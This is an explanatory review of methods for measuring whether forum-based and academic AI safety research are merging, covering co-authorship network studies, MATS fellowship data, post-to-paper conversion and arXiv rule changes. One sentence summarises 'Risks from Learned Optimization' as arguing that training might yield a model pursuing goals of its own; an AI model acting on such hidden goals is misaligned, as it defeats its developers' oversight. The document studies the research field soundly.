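
*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2026) uses several of these methods to compare AI safety with AI ethics, which deals mainly with present harms and with fairness, accountability and transparency. Forum-based and academic safety researchers would both count as safety in its data, so a paper by one of each would produce a tie within the safety group. If forum-based and academic safety research merged, the study's homophily figure would rise or stay the same.

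The dataset began as 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences: four in machine learning and AI, five in language processing, and three on ethics, fairness or trustworthy systems. It excludes the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, which were not yet available. A search for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, drawn from surveys of each field, narrowed the set to 11,831 papers. A language model then screened their titles and abstracts and kept 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

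The second filter was necessary because the keywords also matched many irrelevant papers. On 225 papers that the authors had labelled by hand, the safety keywords found 91% of the safety papers but also matched 41% of the papers that weren't about safety. The ethics keywords found 80% of the ethics papers but also matched 56% of the papers that weren't about ethics. The language model agreed with each of two human readers on more than 90% of a sample of 120 decisions.

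They used the keywords again to label the remaining papers. A paper's score was its number of safety matches divided by its total number of matches. A paper with a score of 1 was labeled "pure" safety, one with a score of 0 pure ethics, and anything in between mixed. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. They scored each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers together.

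Roytburg and Miller built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and found a homophily of 83.1%, meaning that 83.1% of co-authorship ties joined two researchers from the same group. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both because of how cross-group ties are counted. Out of every 1,000 ties, about 469 joined two safety researchers, 362 joined two ethics researchers and 169 joined one of each. Each group's denominator includes all 169 cross-group ties, so the safety figure is 469 out of 638 and the ethics figure is 362 out of 531. The overall figure includes them only once, giving 831 out of 1,000.

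In the same counts, safety researchers had about 55% of the tie-ends, so 51% of ties would have stayed within a group if researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to group, compared with the 83.1% observed. Ties crossed between groups about a third as often as expected by chance (a mixing ratio of about 0.34). Roytburg and Miller also compared the observed homophily with two null models, one that shuffled the labels and one that rewired the ties. They ran each 1,000 times and report a significant difference from both. Given their labels, the separation is well beyond chance.

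### The authors labelled "mixed"

The author labels are the weakest part of the study. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 1,233 were labeled pure safety, 1,003 pure ethics and 2,328, or 51%, mixed. The paper defines homophily in terms of ties between two safety authors or two ethics authors, but doesn't explain how it treats the mixed authors.

A pure safety author has no paper with an ethics keyword, and a pure ethics author has no paper with a safety keyword. The two can't have written a paper together, because it would have to be both pure safety and pure ethics. If Roytburg and Miller had simply dropped the mixed authors, no co-authorship tie could have linked the two groups, and homophily would have been exactly 100%. The homophily they report is lower, so they must have handled mixed authors some other way.

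They probably didn't keep mixed authors as a third group either. Apart from rounding, the overall, safety and ethics figures are consistent with there being only two groups, both at the start and at each of the four later stages, when they removed the most connected authors. They most likely assigned each mixed author to whichever side had more of that author's keywords. Checking their published code should settle the question.

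The paper describes the 83.1% as collaboration between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", but at least half the people in the network had matched keywords from both lists. An author with six safety matches and five ethics matches would count as a safety researcher, and her work with other safety researchers would count as insularity. However, some authors who matched both lists may never have worked across the fields. Both lists contain terms about transparency, for example, so a purely technical paper on interpretability could easily match an ethics keyword.

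The study also labels researchers using the same papers that create their co-authorship ties, which can hide collaboration between the two fields. Suppose an ethics researcher publishes a paper on biased hiring software that matches three ethics keywords, then joins a safety team for a paper that matches five safety keywords. Five of her eight matches are now for safety, so the study would label her a safety researcher and count her ties to the team as within-group.

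Circular labelling, in which an author's label comes from the same papers as her co-authorship ties, raises homophily, and the null models can't correct for it. Shuffling the labels or rewiring the ties breaks the connection between an author's label and her papers, so circular labelling could account for part of the gap in separation between the real network and the random ones. Labelling authors by the venue of their first publication would avoid the problem, except for those whose first publication is a joint one.

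Roytburg and Miller also built a network of papers, with a tie between any two that share an author. Its homophily was lower, at 71.2%, and by the same arithmetic as before its mixing ratio was about 0.60. They attribute the difference to a few bridge authors whose work connects the two literatures. The circular labels could also explain part of it. Someone who has written one safety paper and one ethics paper creates a cross-group tie in the paper network but gets a single label in the author network. A paper's label also comes from its own text, regardless of who wrote it. The paper network is probably fairer in this respect, but it gives prolific authors a lot of weight, since one person with 20 papers creates 190 ties.

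### Path lengths and bridges

Two researchers who have never written together may still be linked through a shared co-author or a longer chain. Roytburg and Miller measured the length of these chains by counting ties and by a weighted distance, in which a tie is shorter the more papers two people have written together. Pairs from different fields tended to be further apart than pairs from the same field. Chains of five ties or fewer connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the field labels at random.

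The two fields look less separate when the pairs are broken down by group. Within five co-authorship steps, 23.6% of safety pairs were connected but only 15.0% of ethics pairs, and a safety researcher and an ethics researcher were slightly more likely to be connected than two ethics researchers were. Much of the gap between cross-field pairs and the average for within-field pairs seems to come from safety researchers being unusually close to one another. At seven steps, that gap was no longer significant.

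They also found that the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of the shortest chains between the fields, and the best-connected 5% were on 88.1%. The abstract attributes a similar figure to 5% of papers, but the results table counts authors. They conclude from these figures that exchange between the fields depends on a small elite.

| Share of safety–ethics chains | Real network | Labels shuffled | Ties rewired |
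|---|---|---|---|
| Through the top 1%, nobody removed | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Through the top 1%, 100 authors removed | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Through the top 5%, nobody removed | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Through the top 5%, 100 authors removed | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| Through the top 5%, 200 authors removed | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

With the "safety" and "ethics" labels shuffled, the top 5% still carry 86.4% of the chains, less than two percentage points below the real figure. Most of the concentration therefore seems to come from the shape of the co-authorship network, in which a few people have a great many ties, and would appear however the authors were divided. The gap between the real and rewired networks is larger, probably because rewiring breaks up research groups that form around senior authors.

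Roytburg and Miller treat the fall to 0.0% after removing 100 authors as evidence that the connection between the fields is fragile. But the figure also falls to 0.0% in both null models, probably because removing the 100 best-connected people removes the 46 whose share the study measures. The fall therefore doesn't show that the fields would lose contact without them.

Better evidence that bridge authors matter is that removing the 400 best-connected authors, about 9% of the network, raised homophily from 83.1% to 90.7%. The mixing ratio implied by the group figures fell from 0.34 to 0.19, so these authors co-authored across fields more than others did. A forum study could run the same test, which would be especially useful where a few people, such as professors who also post on the forum, might account for most of the cross-group ties.

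### Who the network leaves out

Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citations because they consider it a more direct sign of collaboration. They excluded preprints because preprints haven't been peer reviewed and so may not represent participation in a field, because many would appear again as conference papers, and because they couldn't practically find all the relevant ones without following links from known authors or papers, which would influence the shape of the network. The last concern also applies to hand-picked collections, such as the 200-paper network in *What holds AI safety together*.

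These choices are reasonable for comparing safety with ethics, since both fields publish at conferences. In a study of forum-based and academic research, the same exclusion would leave only the forum authors who had already published at a conference, who are also the most likely to have academic co-authors. The two communities would probably look closer than they are. Double counting is easier to fix, by matching each preprint to its published version and keeping only one.

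Roytburg and Miller dropped authors with a single paper, who made up 78% of the people in the dataset. They explain that including them would have made the network too sparse, and that homophily would have depended on how many one-paper authors each field had. That is a real problem, because a one-paper author's label comes from the same paper as all her ties. But the exclusion also changed the mix of authors, since only 9% of those dropped were mixed, compared with 51% of those who remained. This is mostly because someone with one paper has had fewer chances to match both lists.

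For forum-based research, the same rule would hide many newcomers, including people who complete a fellowship programme and publish one paper with a university mentor. If the communities are merging through such programmes, much of the evidence would be in papers by first-time authors. Keeping these authors and labelling them by what they did before the paper, where a record exists, would take more work but preserve more of this evidence.

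Roytburg and Miller report a single homophily figure, 83.1%, for all six years together, so it can't show whether separation rose or fell. The figure mostly describes recent work, because their corpus grew from 510 papers in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024 and two-thirds of it dates from 2023 or later. Measuring merging requires a separate network for each period. Single years would leave few authors with more than one paper, so overlapping periods of two or three years would probably work better.

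## Who writes with whom in AI safety

*What holds AI safety together*, a 2026 LessWrong post, is the closest thing to a map of co-authorship across AI safety. Anna Thieser and other social science doctoral students at Columbia University analysed 200 papers published between 2015 and 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. They studied how universities, companies and non-profits work together, so their numbers describe the division between sectors, not between forum-based and academic authors, who work in all three. They also pooled all eleven years, so the numbers can't show a trend.

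The team chose the papers by hand, aiming for those that people in the field consider canonical. They began with landmark papers, then looked for more through X, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and Google Scholar searches for prominent researchers. They checked the result against four reading lists: LessWrong's selection of its best AI safety posts, the Berkeley centre's recommended materials, a Harvard syllabus by Boaz Barak and the references in a textbook by Dan Hendrycks. Papers that both LessWrong readers and Barak consider essential may well have better-connected authors than the average safety paper.

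### One connected component

Over 95% of the authors belong to a single connected component, so a chain of co-authors links any two of them. The team took this as a sign of a densely connected community, although academic and company authors formed distinct clusters within it.

A single connected component is weak evidence that the two groups are merging, because one shared author is enough to connect two papers and everyone on them. Suppose forum authors wrote 100 papers and academics wrote another 100, with nine authors on each paper and enough overlap within each set to connect all its papers. If one forum author replaces one academic on a single paper, all 200 papers form one component. But only 8 of the roughly 7,200 co-author ties cross between the groups, so homophily, the share of ties within a group, is 99.9%.

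Real co-authorship networks can also be connected yet divided. Roytburg and Miller found chains of co-authors linking safety and ethics researchers, even though 83% of ties stayed within one field.

The search method made a single component even more likely, because a prominent researcher's other papers share an author with at least one item already on the list.

### Betweenness and job changes

The team also wanted to know who holds the network together, and for this they used *betweenness*. An author's betweenness counts how often she is on the shortest chain between two other people:

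betweenness of v = Σ σₛₜ(v) ÷ σₛₜ

The sum runs over every pair of other authors, s and t, where σₛₜ is the number of shortest chains between them and σₛₜ(v) is the number of those that pass through v. *Women, artificial intelligence, and key positions in collaboration networks* (2022) calls authors with high scores "gatekeepers", because they can pass information between groups that have no other contact.

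Betweenness scores depend on what counts as a tie. In *The Genetic Programming Collaboration Network and its Communities* (2007), W. Banzhaf had the highest betweenness and W. B. Langdon the fifth highest when editing a volume together counted as a tie. Without those ties, Langdon came first and Banzhaf third.

In the 200-paper network, authors with more than one affiliation made up less than 10% of all authors but more than 60% of those above the 75th percentile of betweenness. Most of them had moved between institutions in mid-career. The team concluded that a small group of such people, many of whom had switched between universities and industry, keeps the field connected.

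These two percentages can both be right only if no more than about 300 people were above the cutoff. A quarter of 1,815 authors is 454, and 60% of those is 272, but 10% of all the authors is only 181. The group above the cutoff could easily be smaller than a quarter, because anyone with a single paper in the corpus has a betweenness of zero. Her co-authors are all on that paper and so have direct ties to one another, which means no shortest chain needs to go through her. If more than three-quarters of the authors score zero, the 75th percentile is itself zero, and the authors above it are those with any betweenness at all.

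That weakens the finding, because an author needs at least two papers in the corpus both to have any betweenness and to show different affiliations on different papers. Suppose that 290 authors have two or more papers, that all of them score above zero, and that 180 have changed affiliation. People with several affiliations would then be 62% of the top group and just under 10% of all authors. Those shares match the reported figures, even though in this example changing jobs has nothing to do with connecting people.

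The team reports that the pattern holds at any threshold, but this doesn't remove the problem, since prolific authors have more chances both to change jobs and to link separate teams. Comparing authors with the same number of papers would be a fairer test. The conclusion may still be right, since someone who moves from Berkeley to Anthropic gains a second set of colleagues.

### How much a large paper counts

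A paper with 50 authors creates 1,225 co-authorship ties and can dominate a network of smaller papers. The usual remedy is to give each of its ties less weight. The post gives a tie from a paper with n authors a weight of 1/√(n−1) and credits this formula to Newman, but he proposed 1/(n−1) in his 2001 work on scientific collaboration.

The rationale for Newman's version is that the weights of each author's n−1 ties from a paper add up to 1, however long the author list. With the square root, they add up to √(n−1), which is 7 for someone on a 50-author paper.

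| Authors on the paper | Ties | Total weight at 1/(n−1) | Total weight at 1/√(n−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 45 | 5 | 15 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 25 | 175 |

The 50-author paper carries the same weight as 25 two-author papers under Newman's formula and 175 under the formula in the post. This departure from Newman's method may be a typing error or a deliberate compromise between his weights and no weighting.

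The choice of weights doesn't affect the 95% figure, because a component depends only on which ties exist, but it could change the betweenness scores. Newman treated a tie's length as 1 divided by its weight, so people who write together often are closer. Suppose two researchers are tied directly by one 50-author paper and also connected by a chain of four ties, each from a different five-author paper. With Newman's weights, the direct tie has a length of 49 and the chain a length of 16, so the shortest route runs through the three people in the middle of the chain and raises their betweenness. With the square root, the lengths are 7 and 8, so the direct tie is the shortest route and this pair adds nothing to those three people's betweenness.

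The post doesn't specify whether its betweenness scores use the weights. If they do, the square root favours routes through very large papers over routes through small teams. Forum authors tend to write alone or in small teams, so a study of merging that used the same weights could give the people who connect them to academics scores that are too low. The simplest check is to compute the scores with both formulas and without weights.

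### Sorting institutions by sector

The team also drew a network of institutions, linking any two that appear on the same paper. Again, one connected component contained nearly all of them (95.6%). Elite universities had the highest eigenvector centrality, which is high for institutions linked to other high-scoring institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had produced the most papers but ranked much lower on this measure, and the team concluded that the companies are insular.

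In the institution network, the weight of a tie was ln(1 + ab), where a and b are the numbers of authors from each institution. A ten-author paper split five and five gets a weight of 3.3, and one split nine and one gets 2.3. The logarithm limits the influence of large papers more than the square root does in the author network.

The assortativity coefficient for institutions was 0.087, where 0 means that ties form regardless of group. If the groups are sectors, ties between sectors were about 91% as common as expected by chance. The team saw this as support for the idea that collaboration between institutions keeps the AI safety field connected.

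The post doesn't specify which characteristic the coefficient of 0.087 is based on. It could be degree assortativity, a common measure of whether well-connected members of a network tend to have ties with each other. *The relationship between acquaintanceship and coauthorship in scientific collaboration networks* (2011) compared two networks with degree assortativity of 0.013 and −0.060, and the figure was 0.15 among genetic programming researchers. A value of 0.087 would be ordinary for degree assortativity and would reveal nothing about sectors. However, the team's discussion of "same-type clusters" suggests that they meant sectors.

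Even for sectors, the low score is hard to reconcile with the distinct clusters of academic and company authors in the first network. This is probably because a paper written entirely inside one institution creates no tie between institutions. If a company publishes 30 papers on its own and five with universities, only the five create ties, all of them to universities. There are also few large AI companies, and they compete with each other, so we should expect few ties between them. The institutional network therefore makes the sectors look more mixed than the people in them are.

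A researcher's sector is a poor guide to whether they started on the forum. Johannes Treutlein's career, as described in MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, covers all three sectors. In 2022 he joined MATS, the fellowship programme, under Evan Hubinger, who was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He then began a doctorate at the Berkeley centre, and he has worked at Anthropic since 2024. Hubinger also moved to Anthropic, so a paper by the two of them could count as non-profit work, as a tie between a university and a company, or as company work, depending on the year.

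### Fellowship programmes

One reader argued in the comments on the post that the corpus was too small and had probably missed most of the work from fellowship programmes. MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers by then. The reader guessed that adding the papers listed on the websites of MATS, Apart, SPAR and similar organisations would bring the total to 400 or 500. The reader also suspected that universities looked so central because of these programmes, which recruit mentors from other institutions.

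The team agreed that the importance of universities might be an artefact. Mentors list their universities and companies on papers, and fellows may list the graduate programme they are on leave from. The team promised to check how many of the authors with several affiliations were mentors or former fellows. They also planned to repeat the analysis on a larger, less selective corpus, though they had avoided choosing papers by keyword for fear of distorting the picture of such a fragmented field.

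Thieser also wanted a comparison case, perhaps research on AI capabilities or blockchain design. Without one, it is hard to judge whether any of the network's features are unusual.

In the post, the team promised a follow-up with the corrected corpus, but none seems to have appeared by October 2026. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a talk listed for a sociology conference on 9 August 2026, is apparently by the same team. Its abstract repeats the argument that individual researchers with "hybrid credentials" connect universities and companies, but gives no new figures.

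Fellowships can make a co-authorship network overstate or understate how much forum-based and academic researchers work together. Suppose a LessWrong regular takes time off from her master's degree at Oxford for a fellowship and writes a paper with a mentor at Anthropic who also started on the forum. If she lists Oxford as her affiliation, the paper looks like a collaboration between a university and a company, though both authors come from the forum. Now suppose a doctoral student who has never posted on LessWrong writes a paper with a mentor from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and lists the fellowship as his affiliation. That paper does connect forum-based and academic research, but the network shows only two non-profits.

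Many fellows do have a university affiliation to list. According to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, 48% of that winter's 63 fellows were studying for a degree and another 10% already had a PhD. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, a survey of 72 people from earlier cohorts, found that 20% had a PhD and the rest were evenly split between those with a master's and those with only a bachelor's. None of these figures measures how many fellows had posted on the forum before they arrived.

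Most MATS mentors work outside universities, judging by the program's advertising. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* lists eleven of their employers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, and none is a university. Advertisements list the employers most likely to attract applicants, so some mentors may well be professors. But if the list is at all representative, the university affiliations on MATS papers come more from fellows than from mentors, which would support the team's second explanation.

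### What fellows publish and where they go

MATS had 20 mentors in the winter of 2023–24. *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*, an unsigned working analysis by MATS from 2026, puts a typical cohort at about 100 mentors and 120 fellows. About 120 of the roughly 2,200 people who applied for the summer 2026 cohort received offers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications rose roughly twentyfold in three years.

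By September 2026, MATS had counted 631 participants since late 2021, more than 220 papers and over 19,000 citations. A paper can count towards these totals even if most of its authors had no connection to the programme. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), which MATS features, has 19 authors, and MATS identifies one of them, Meg Tong, as its fellow. Only 18 of the paper's 171 co-author pairs include her.

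Papers also take time to appear. In the working analysis, MATS found a publication for only 12 of the 87 fellows in cohort 9, who had had about six months to publish. In cohorts 5 to 8, it found one for 134 of the 179 fellows who stayed on for the programme's extension and 69 of the 116 who didn't. The extra months probably don't explain the whole difference, because MATS is likely to select its most productive fellows for the extension. This delay means that a study of merging will have few papers from the latest and largest cohorts in its most recent years, so mixing through fellowships may seem to level off when it hasn't.

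A corpus of papers would miss much of what MATS fellows write. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports that 68% of survey respondents had published alignment research during or since the programme, most commonly as LessWrong posts (45%). Of the 36 fellows covered in *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, 75% had published a paper, a forum post or code. A conference had accepted work from 57% of those who had published, or about 43% of all 36 fellows.

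In the same survey, 63% of respondents had met a research collaborator through MATS. It's less clear how many of those collaborators came from the other community, since two forum authors who met would count just as much as a forum author and a professor.

Some researchers have moved between the two communities, in both directions. Marius Hobbhahn did a doctorate in machine learning, joined MATS under Hubinger, published several interpretability pieces on LessWrong and went on to lead Apollo Research, an alignment organisation. Jesse Hoogland, also one of Hubinger's fellows, now runs Timaeus and has written papers with its head of research, Daniel Murfet, a former Melbourne mathematician. Their co-authorship is a good candidate for a tie between the communities, although Murfet also has a forum profile.

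MATS says that 75% of its alumni work in AI alignment, transparency or security. In its call for autumn 2026, it gave a figure of 80%, but only for people who had finished before 2025, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that career outcomes have worsened. Employers include the large AI companies and many safety non-profits, and some alumni have joined Mila in Montreal or university groups at Berkeley, New York University and Northeastern. MATS gives no breakdown by sector.

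*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined the profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, 218 of them from MATS, and found that most of those still in AI safety worked at non-profits. It covered only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, and its author described his judgements about who works in AI safety as quick and subjective. If he is roughly right, a study that sorts authors by sector would put most former fellows still in AI safety in the non-profit group.

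He also found that 139 of the 647, or 21.5%, had done a second fellowship. Each programme can add another affiliation to an author's papers. Some of the well-connected authors with several affiliations in the 200-paper network may therefore have moved from one safety programme to the next, in which case their multiple affiliations would be weak evidence of contact with mainstream machine learning.

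### Counting mixed papers directly

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a count of papers co-written by forum-based and academic researchers. The MATS papers would be a practical place to start. For its working analysis, MATS linked fellows' publications to their applications, which record education and, for recent cohorts, earlier publications. Someone with access to those records could add each fellow's forum history, label mentors and other co-authors by where they first published, and calculate the yearly share of papers with authors from both groups. There are a little over 220 papers, so one person could check every label by hand. The result would describe only one programme, and its papers are probably more mixed than the rest of the field's because MATS exists to introduce newcomers to established researchers.

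## From forum posts to arXiv papers and journals

Most co-authorship data come from papers, so a forum author usually appears in them only after writing one. Two measures track this step. *Post-to-paper conversion* is the share of forum posts that later became papers, and *author migration* is the share of authors who began on the forum and later published papers. The measures can differ because an author who stops posting and writes papers that aren't based on earlier posts counts only toward migration, while one who turns ten posts into papers counts ten times toward conversion but once toward migration.

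Nobody appears to have published either figure for the Alignment Forum. Both would measure a change of venue, which can happen without new ties to academics.

### Matching posts to papers

To calculate conversion, a study would take every post from one year and search for papers with similar text and at least one author in common. Software can rank the candidate pairs, but someone has to read the closest ones, because two pieces by one author on one subject aren't always the same work. The delay is the time between the post and the paper's first public version.

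Researchers often publish a paper first and then post a summary of it on the forum. The texts match closely, but the delay from post to paper is negative, so nothing has moved from the forum to arXiv. If academics start advertising their papers on the forum, a study that ignores the dates will wrongly find that more posts are turning into papers.

Duplicates also inflate the count. A series of posts may become one paper, which may then exist as a preprint, a workshop paper and a conference paper. Suppose a study matches 30 of 200 posts from 2022 to papers, a conversion rate of 15%. Fourteen of the 30 summarize papers that were already public, ten come from two five-post series that each became one paper, and six are single posts. If the study removes the summaries and counts each series once, 8 of the remaining 178 pieces of work became papers, a rate of 4.5%.

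Text matching can also miss posts that became papers. An author who expands a short post may rewrite nearly every sentence, and new co-authors may rewrite the rest. Links between the two versions help identify these cases when authors have provided them.

Recent posts have had less time to become papers, so studies usually set a fixed window, such as two years. They count only papers that appear within two years of the post and leave out posts less than two years old.

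### Following authors

To measure migration, a study would group authors by the year of their first forum post, exclude anyone who had already published a paper, and record when each of the others first published one. Recent years pose the same problem here, as these invented figures show.

| | Began in 2019 | Began in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 100 | 100 |
| Published a paper by October 2026 | 30 | 18 |
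| Published a paper within two years of their first post | 10 | 16 |
| Left research within two years without a paper | 40 | 20 |

As of October 2026, the older group is well ahead, but its members have had four more years to publish. The newer group published sooner when both are compared over equal periods.

The two-year rate rose from 10% to 16% among all authors, but only from 17% (10 of 60) to 20% (16 of 80) among those who didn't leave (last row). Part of the increase therefore came from people staying in research longer, perhaps because there were more jobs, and not from a greater tendency to write papers.

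Medical researchers have a similar problem with patients who drop out of trials. Their standard method, survival analysis, uses each patient's data up to the day it ends, but it assumes that patients who leave are as likely to have the outcome being studied later as those who stay. That assumption is doubtful for a forum author who has left for a job in finance, so a study of migration should report leaving research as a separate outcome.

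A single paper doesn't show that an author has moved from the forum to academic publishing, since she may publish once and go back to posting. It would be better to record how many posts and papers each author writes every year, and who her co-authors are. If they all began on the forum too, she has changed venue without working with researchers from outside it.

### The argument for arXiv

In 2022, a forum author argued that many posts on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong could easily be on arXiv too. More people would read them, some would build on them, and researchers outside the alignment community might offer useful feedback. Citations would attract further readers. Conference publication would bring more of these benefits but take much more work. The author thought most LessWrong posts should stay only on LessWrong, and that arXiv made most sense for research with an audience beyond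 the forum.

Submitting a forum post to arXiv was supposed to be easy. If the post already looked like a paper, it could be as simple as making a PDF and take less than an hour. One commenter with 28 papers on arXiv said he had never had a problem with moderation and usually needed less than 15 minutes.

Others had more trouble getting their posts onto arXiv. Neel Nanda submitted a PDF printout of his post on grokking, which is when a neural network suddenly learns a general rule long after it has memorised its training examples. ArXiv rejected it for being a blog post. He also paid someone about $200 to convert the post to LaTeX, the typesetting system most papers in the field use, but arXiv rejected that version too. Steven Byrnes hired someone to turn his series on brain-like AI into a PDF, which arXiv rejected without giving a reason. He put it on OSF, another free repository.

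A more cautious commenter suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a post that took less than 300 hours of work probably shouldn't go on arXiv. Moderators had warned some professors that they would probably reject work at the level of a Stanford undergraduate team project, so effort and correct formatting weren't enough. The commenter also worried that moving many blog posts to arXiv would annoy the moderators and make it harder to reach the machine learning community.

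It's hard to tell what the moderators wanted. One of them, Thomas Dietterich, apparently liked the content of Nanda's post, which suggests that the format was the problem, but then the LaTeX version should have done better. arXiv did accept a summary report from a project that mapped arguments about AI risk, although the report wasn't written in LaTeX and its diagrams were screenshots.

In a study of conversion, each rejection is a failed attempt to turn a post into a paper. Searching only arXiv would make it look as if Byrnes's series never left the forum, so the search should include OSF and similar repositories. Software changes could also affect conversion. A LessWrong developer nearly finished a feature that exported posts as academic-looking PDFs, but shelved it. If the feature had launched and moderators had accepted the PDFs, conversion could have jumped without any change in who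 was talking to whom.

### What one conversion cost

The best record of how long it takes to turn a forum post into a paper comes from a paper about why people work on agent foundations. Issa Rice first wrote it as a forum post, and David Manheim, who writes for both the forums and peer-reviewed outlets, pushed for a paper. Rice guessed that the post had taken him less than 20 hours to write, not counting most of the reading and thinking, which he had done for another project. He logged 89 hours on turning it into a paper. Manheim thought he had added 20 to 60 hours and that the total was probably closer to 150.

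Those figures add up to between 109 and 149 hours, so 150 is at the top of the range. Even the lower total is more than five times as long as Rice spent writing the post. Manheim thought much of the new text, figures and citations were an improvement, but he saw little value in the more scholarly style or in his struggles with LaTeX margins and diagrams.

He gave two other examples. A paper on Goodhart's law (a measure tends to stop being useful once people aim for it) took about 100 hours to extend and polish after the original post. The report on AI risk arguments needed only a few dozen more hours and a couple of thousand dollars of editing, after a project that had probably taken around 3,000 hours.

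These are mostly rough estimates from people who thought the effort was worthwhile, but they suggest that conversion takes relatively little effort for large projects and a lot for short conceptual posts. If so, the conversion rate will depend heavily on the kind of work people post. A shift on the forum from essays to experiments would raise it even if authors' attitudes to academia stayed the same.

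### Is peer review worth it?

Forum authors disagreed more sharply about peer review. David Krueger, an academic machine learning researcher, said he had urged safety researchers outside universities to publish at machine learning conferences. They told him they could already talk to everyone they wanted to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy to learn. He answered that they were missing people with useful expertise whom they hadn't met, and concluded that funders should make money conditional on readable outputs. He also suggested, in what he called a cynical thought, that not publishing creates a "moat", because anyone interested in the work has to come to the researchers doing it, and better-qualified competitors stay away.

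Several readers rejected the moat theory. Anyone can follow a link to a forum post, and an author who publishes only on LessWrong may lose credit for an idea to someone who writes it up as a paper. One reader thought it much more likely that people found academic writing and review boring and frustrating, and so exaggerated the burden to themselves, unless the burden really was too great.

Byrnes thought they often were. He argued that aiming for a machine learning conference could halve some people's progress, or reduce it further if it changed what they worked on. He had written no peer-reviewed papers about alignment in two years of full-time work, but was confident that more neuroscientists knew his ideas than would have if he had spent his outreach time on papers. He expected that academics who already cared about AI risk would pass on good ideas from the forum, and that some machine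 learning researchers would learn enough jargon to read the posts themselves.

Manheim replied that publication is a public good. The author puts in the effort but most of the benefit goes to other people, so authors who consider only their own interests publish too little. He also thought researchers could easily mistake work for progress when reviewers would quickly have shown that it was incomplete or that someone else had already done it.

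Much of this disagreement is about whether ideas from the forum reach academics without being published as papers. If Byrnes is right, academics could take up more and more of the forum's questions while conversion and migration both stayed low, and neither measure would detect this absorption.

A later commenter wrote that there had been significant movement towards academic publishing over the previous two years. The commenter gave no figures, but a migration study could check the claim.

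### Five posts that became papers

Some well-known cases show how varied the path from post to paper can be.

| Subject | First post | Paper on arXiv | Authors of the post | Authors added for the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of Goodhart's law | December 2017 | March 2018 | Scott Garrabrant | David Manheim |
| *Risks from Learned Optimization* | May 2019 | June 2019 | Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik, Joar Skalse, Scott Garrabrant | None |
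| Arguments for agent foundations | June 2020 | January 2022 | Issa Rice | David Manheim |
| Grokking | August 2022 | January 2023 | Neel Nanda, Tom Lieberum | Lawrence Chan, Jess Smith, Jacob Steinhardt |
| Sparse autoencoders | December 2022 | September 2023 | Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun, Beren Millidge | Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart, Logan Riggs, Robert Huben |

*Risks from Learned Optimization* argued that training might produce a model that pursues goals of its own. It appeared as a series of forum posts and as a paper within days, so it never really moved from one venue to the other. A study that requires a minimum delay between the two versions might exclude it, although it is one of the best-known papers to come out of the forum.

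The grokking work reached arXiv about five months after the post, as a longer paper with three more authors. One of them, Jacob Steinhardt, is a Berkeley professor who has also posted on LessWrong, so whether his co-authorship with Nanda counts as evidence that the communities are mixing depends on how a study labels him.

Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Only Sharkey co-wrote both the interim forum report and the 2023 paper, which had new experiments on language models. It's debatable whether this was one piece of work or two, and a program that matched posts to papers by requiring similar text or the same team would probably miss the connection. At least one of the new authors, Riggs, was already posting on the forum, so most of the paper's co-author ties may not have crossed between communities.

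These examples don't show what share of forum posts become papers. People remember these posts partly because they led to successful papers, and the Alignment Forum had more than 2,000 others by early 2022. Calculating the share requires a complete list or random sample of posts, including those whose authors never tried to write a paper.

### Changes in arXiv's rules

ArXiv has changed its rules several times since late 2025, and each change could alter the number of forum authors there even if the communities themselves stayed the same.

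arXiv moderators used to accept computer science review articles and position papers at their own discretion, but *Attention Authors* made peer review a condition. HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* describes the earlier practice and quotes arXiv's reason for the change, which was that language models had made papers without new results quick and easy to write. The rule lengthens the delay for argumentative forum posts that still reach arXiv, because an author who could once upload a position paper the week she finished it now has to wait for a journal or conference to accept it.

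arXiv's endorsement rule of January 2026 affects authors' first papers, which are what a migration study counts. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, told Jones (2026) that the rule was "mostly to try and discourage very junior, unskilled people" from submitting rubbish. Library Learning Space reported that people who have already posted in the same section of arXiv don't need an endorsement. Forum authors who moved early can therefore keep submitting without one, while newcomers have to find an endorser.

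arXiv's upload rule could make the communities appear to mix. It applies to whoever submits the paper, so a newcomer can avoid it by writing with someone who already has papers on arXiv. If more forum newcomers take on an experienced academic co-author for this reason, the rule will increase co-authorship between the two groups.

In May 2026, arXiv announced one-year bans for authors who submit unchecked AI-generated text. Moderators look for evidence such as invented references and leftover chatbot comments (CERN Courier, 2026). After the ban, an author's papers must pass peer review before arXiv will accept them (ETV Bharat, 2026). The policy probably affects few forum authors.

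Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has also limited how many papers each person can submit. According to The Insider (2026), the limit is two per calendar month, including rejected papers, and a paper counts only towards the limit of the person who uploads it. Teams can get around this by taking turns to upload. The limit would be a bigger obstacle to an idea from the forum discussions, that one person could convert and submit other people's posts as a job, because that person could now submit only 24 papers a year.

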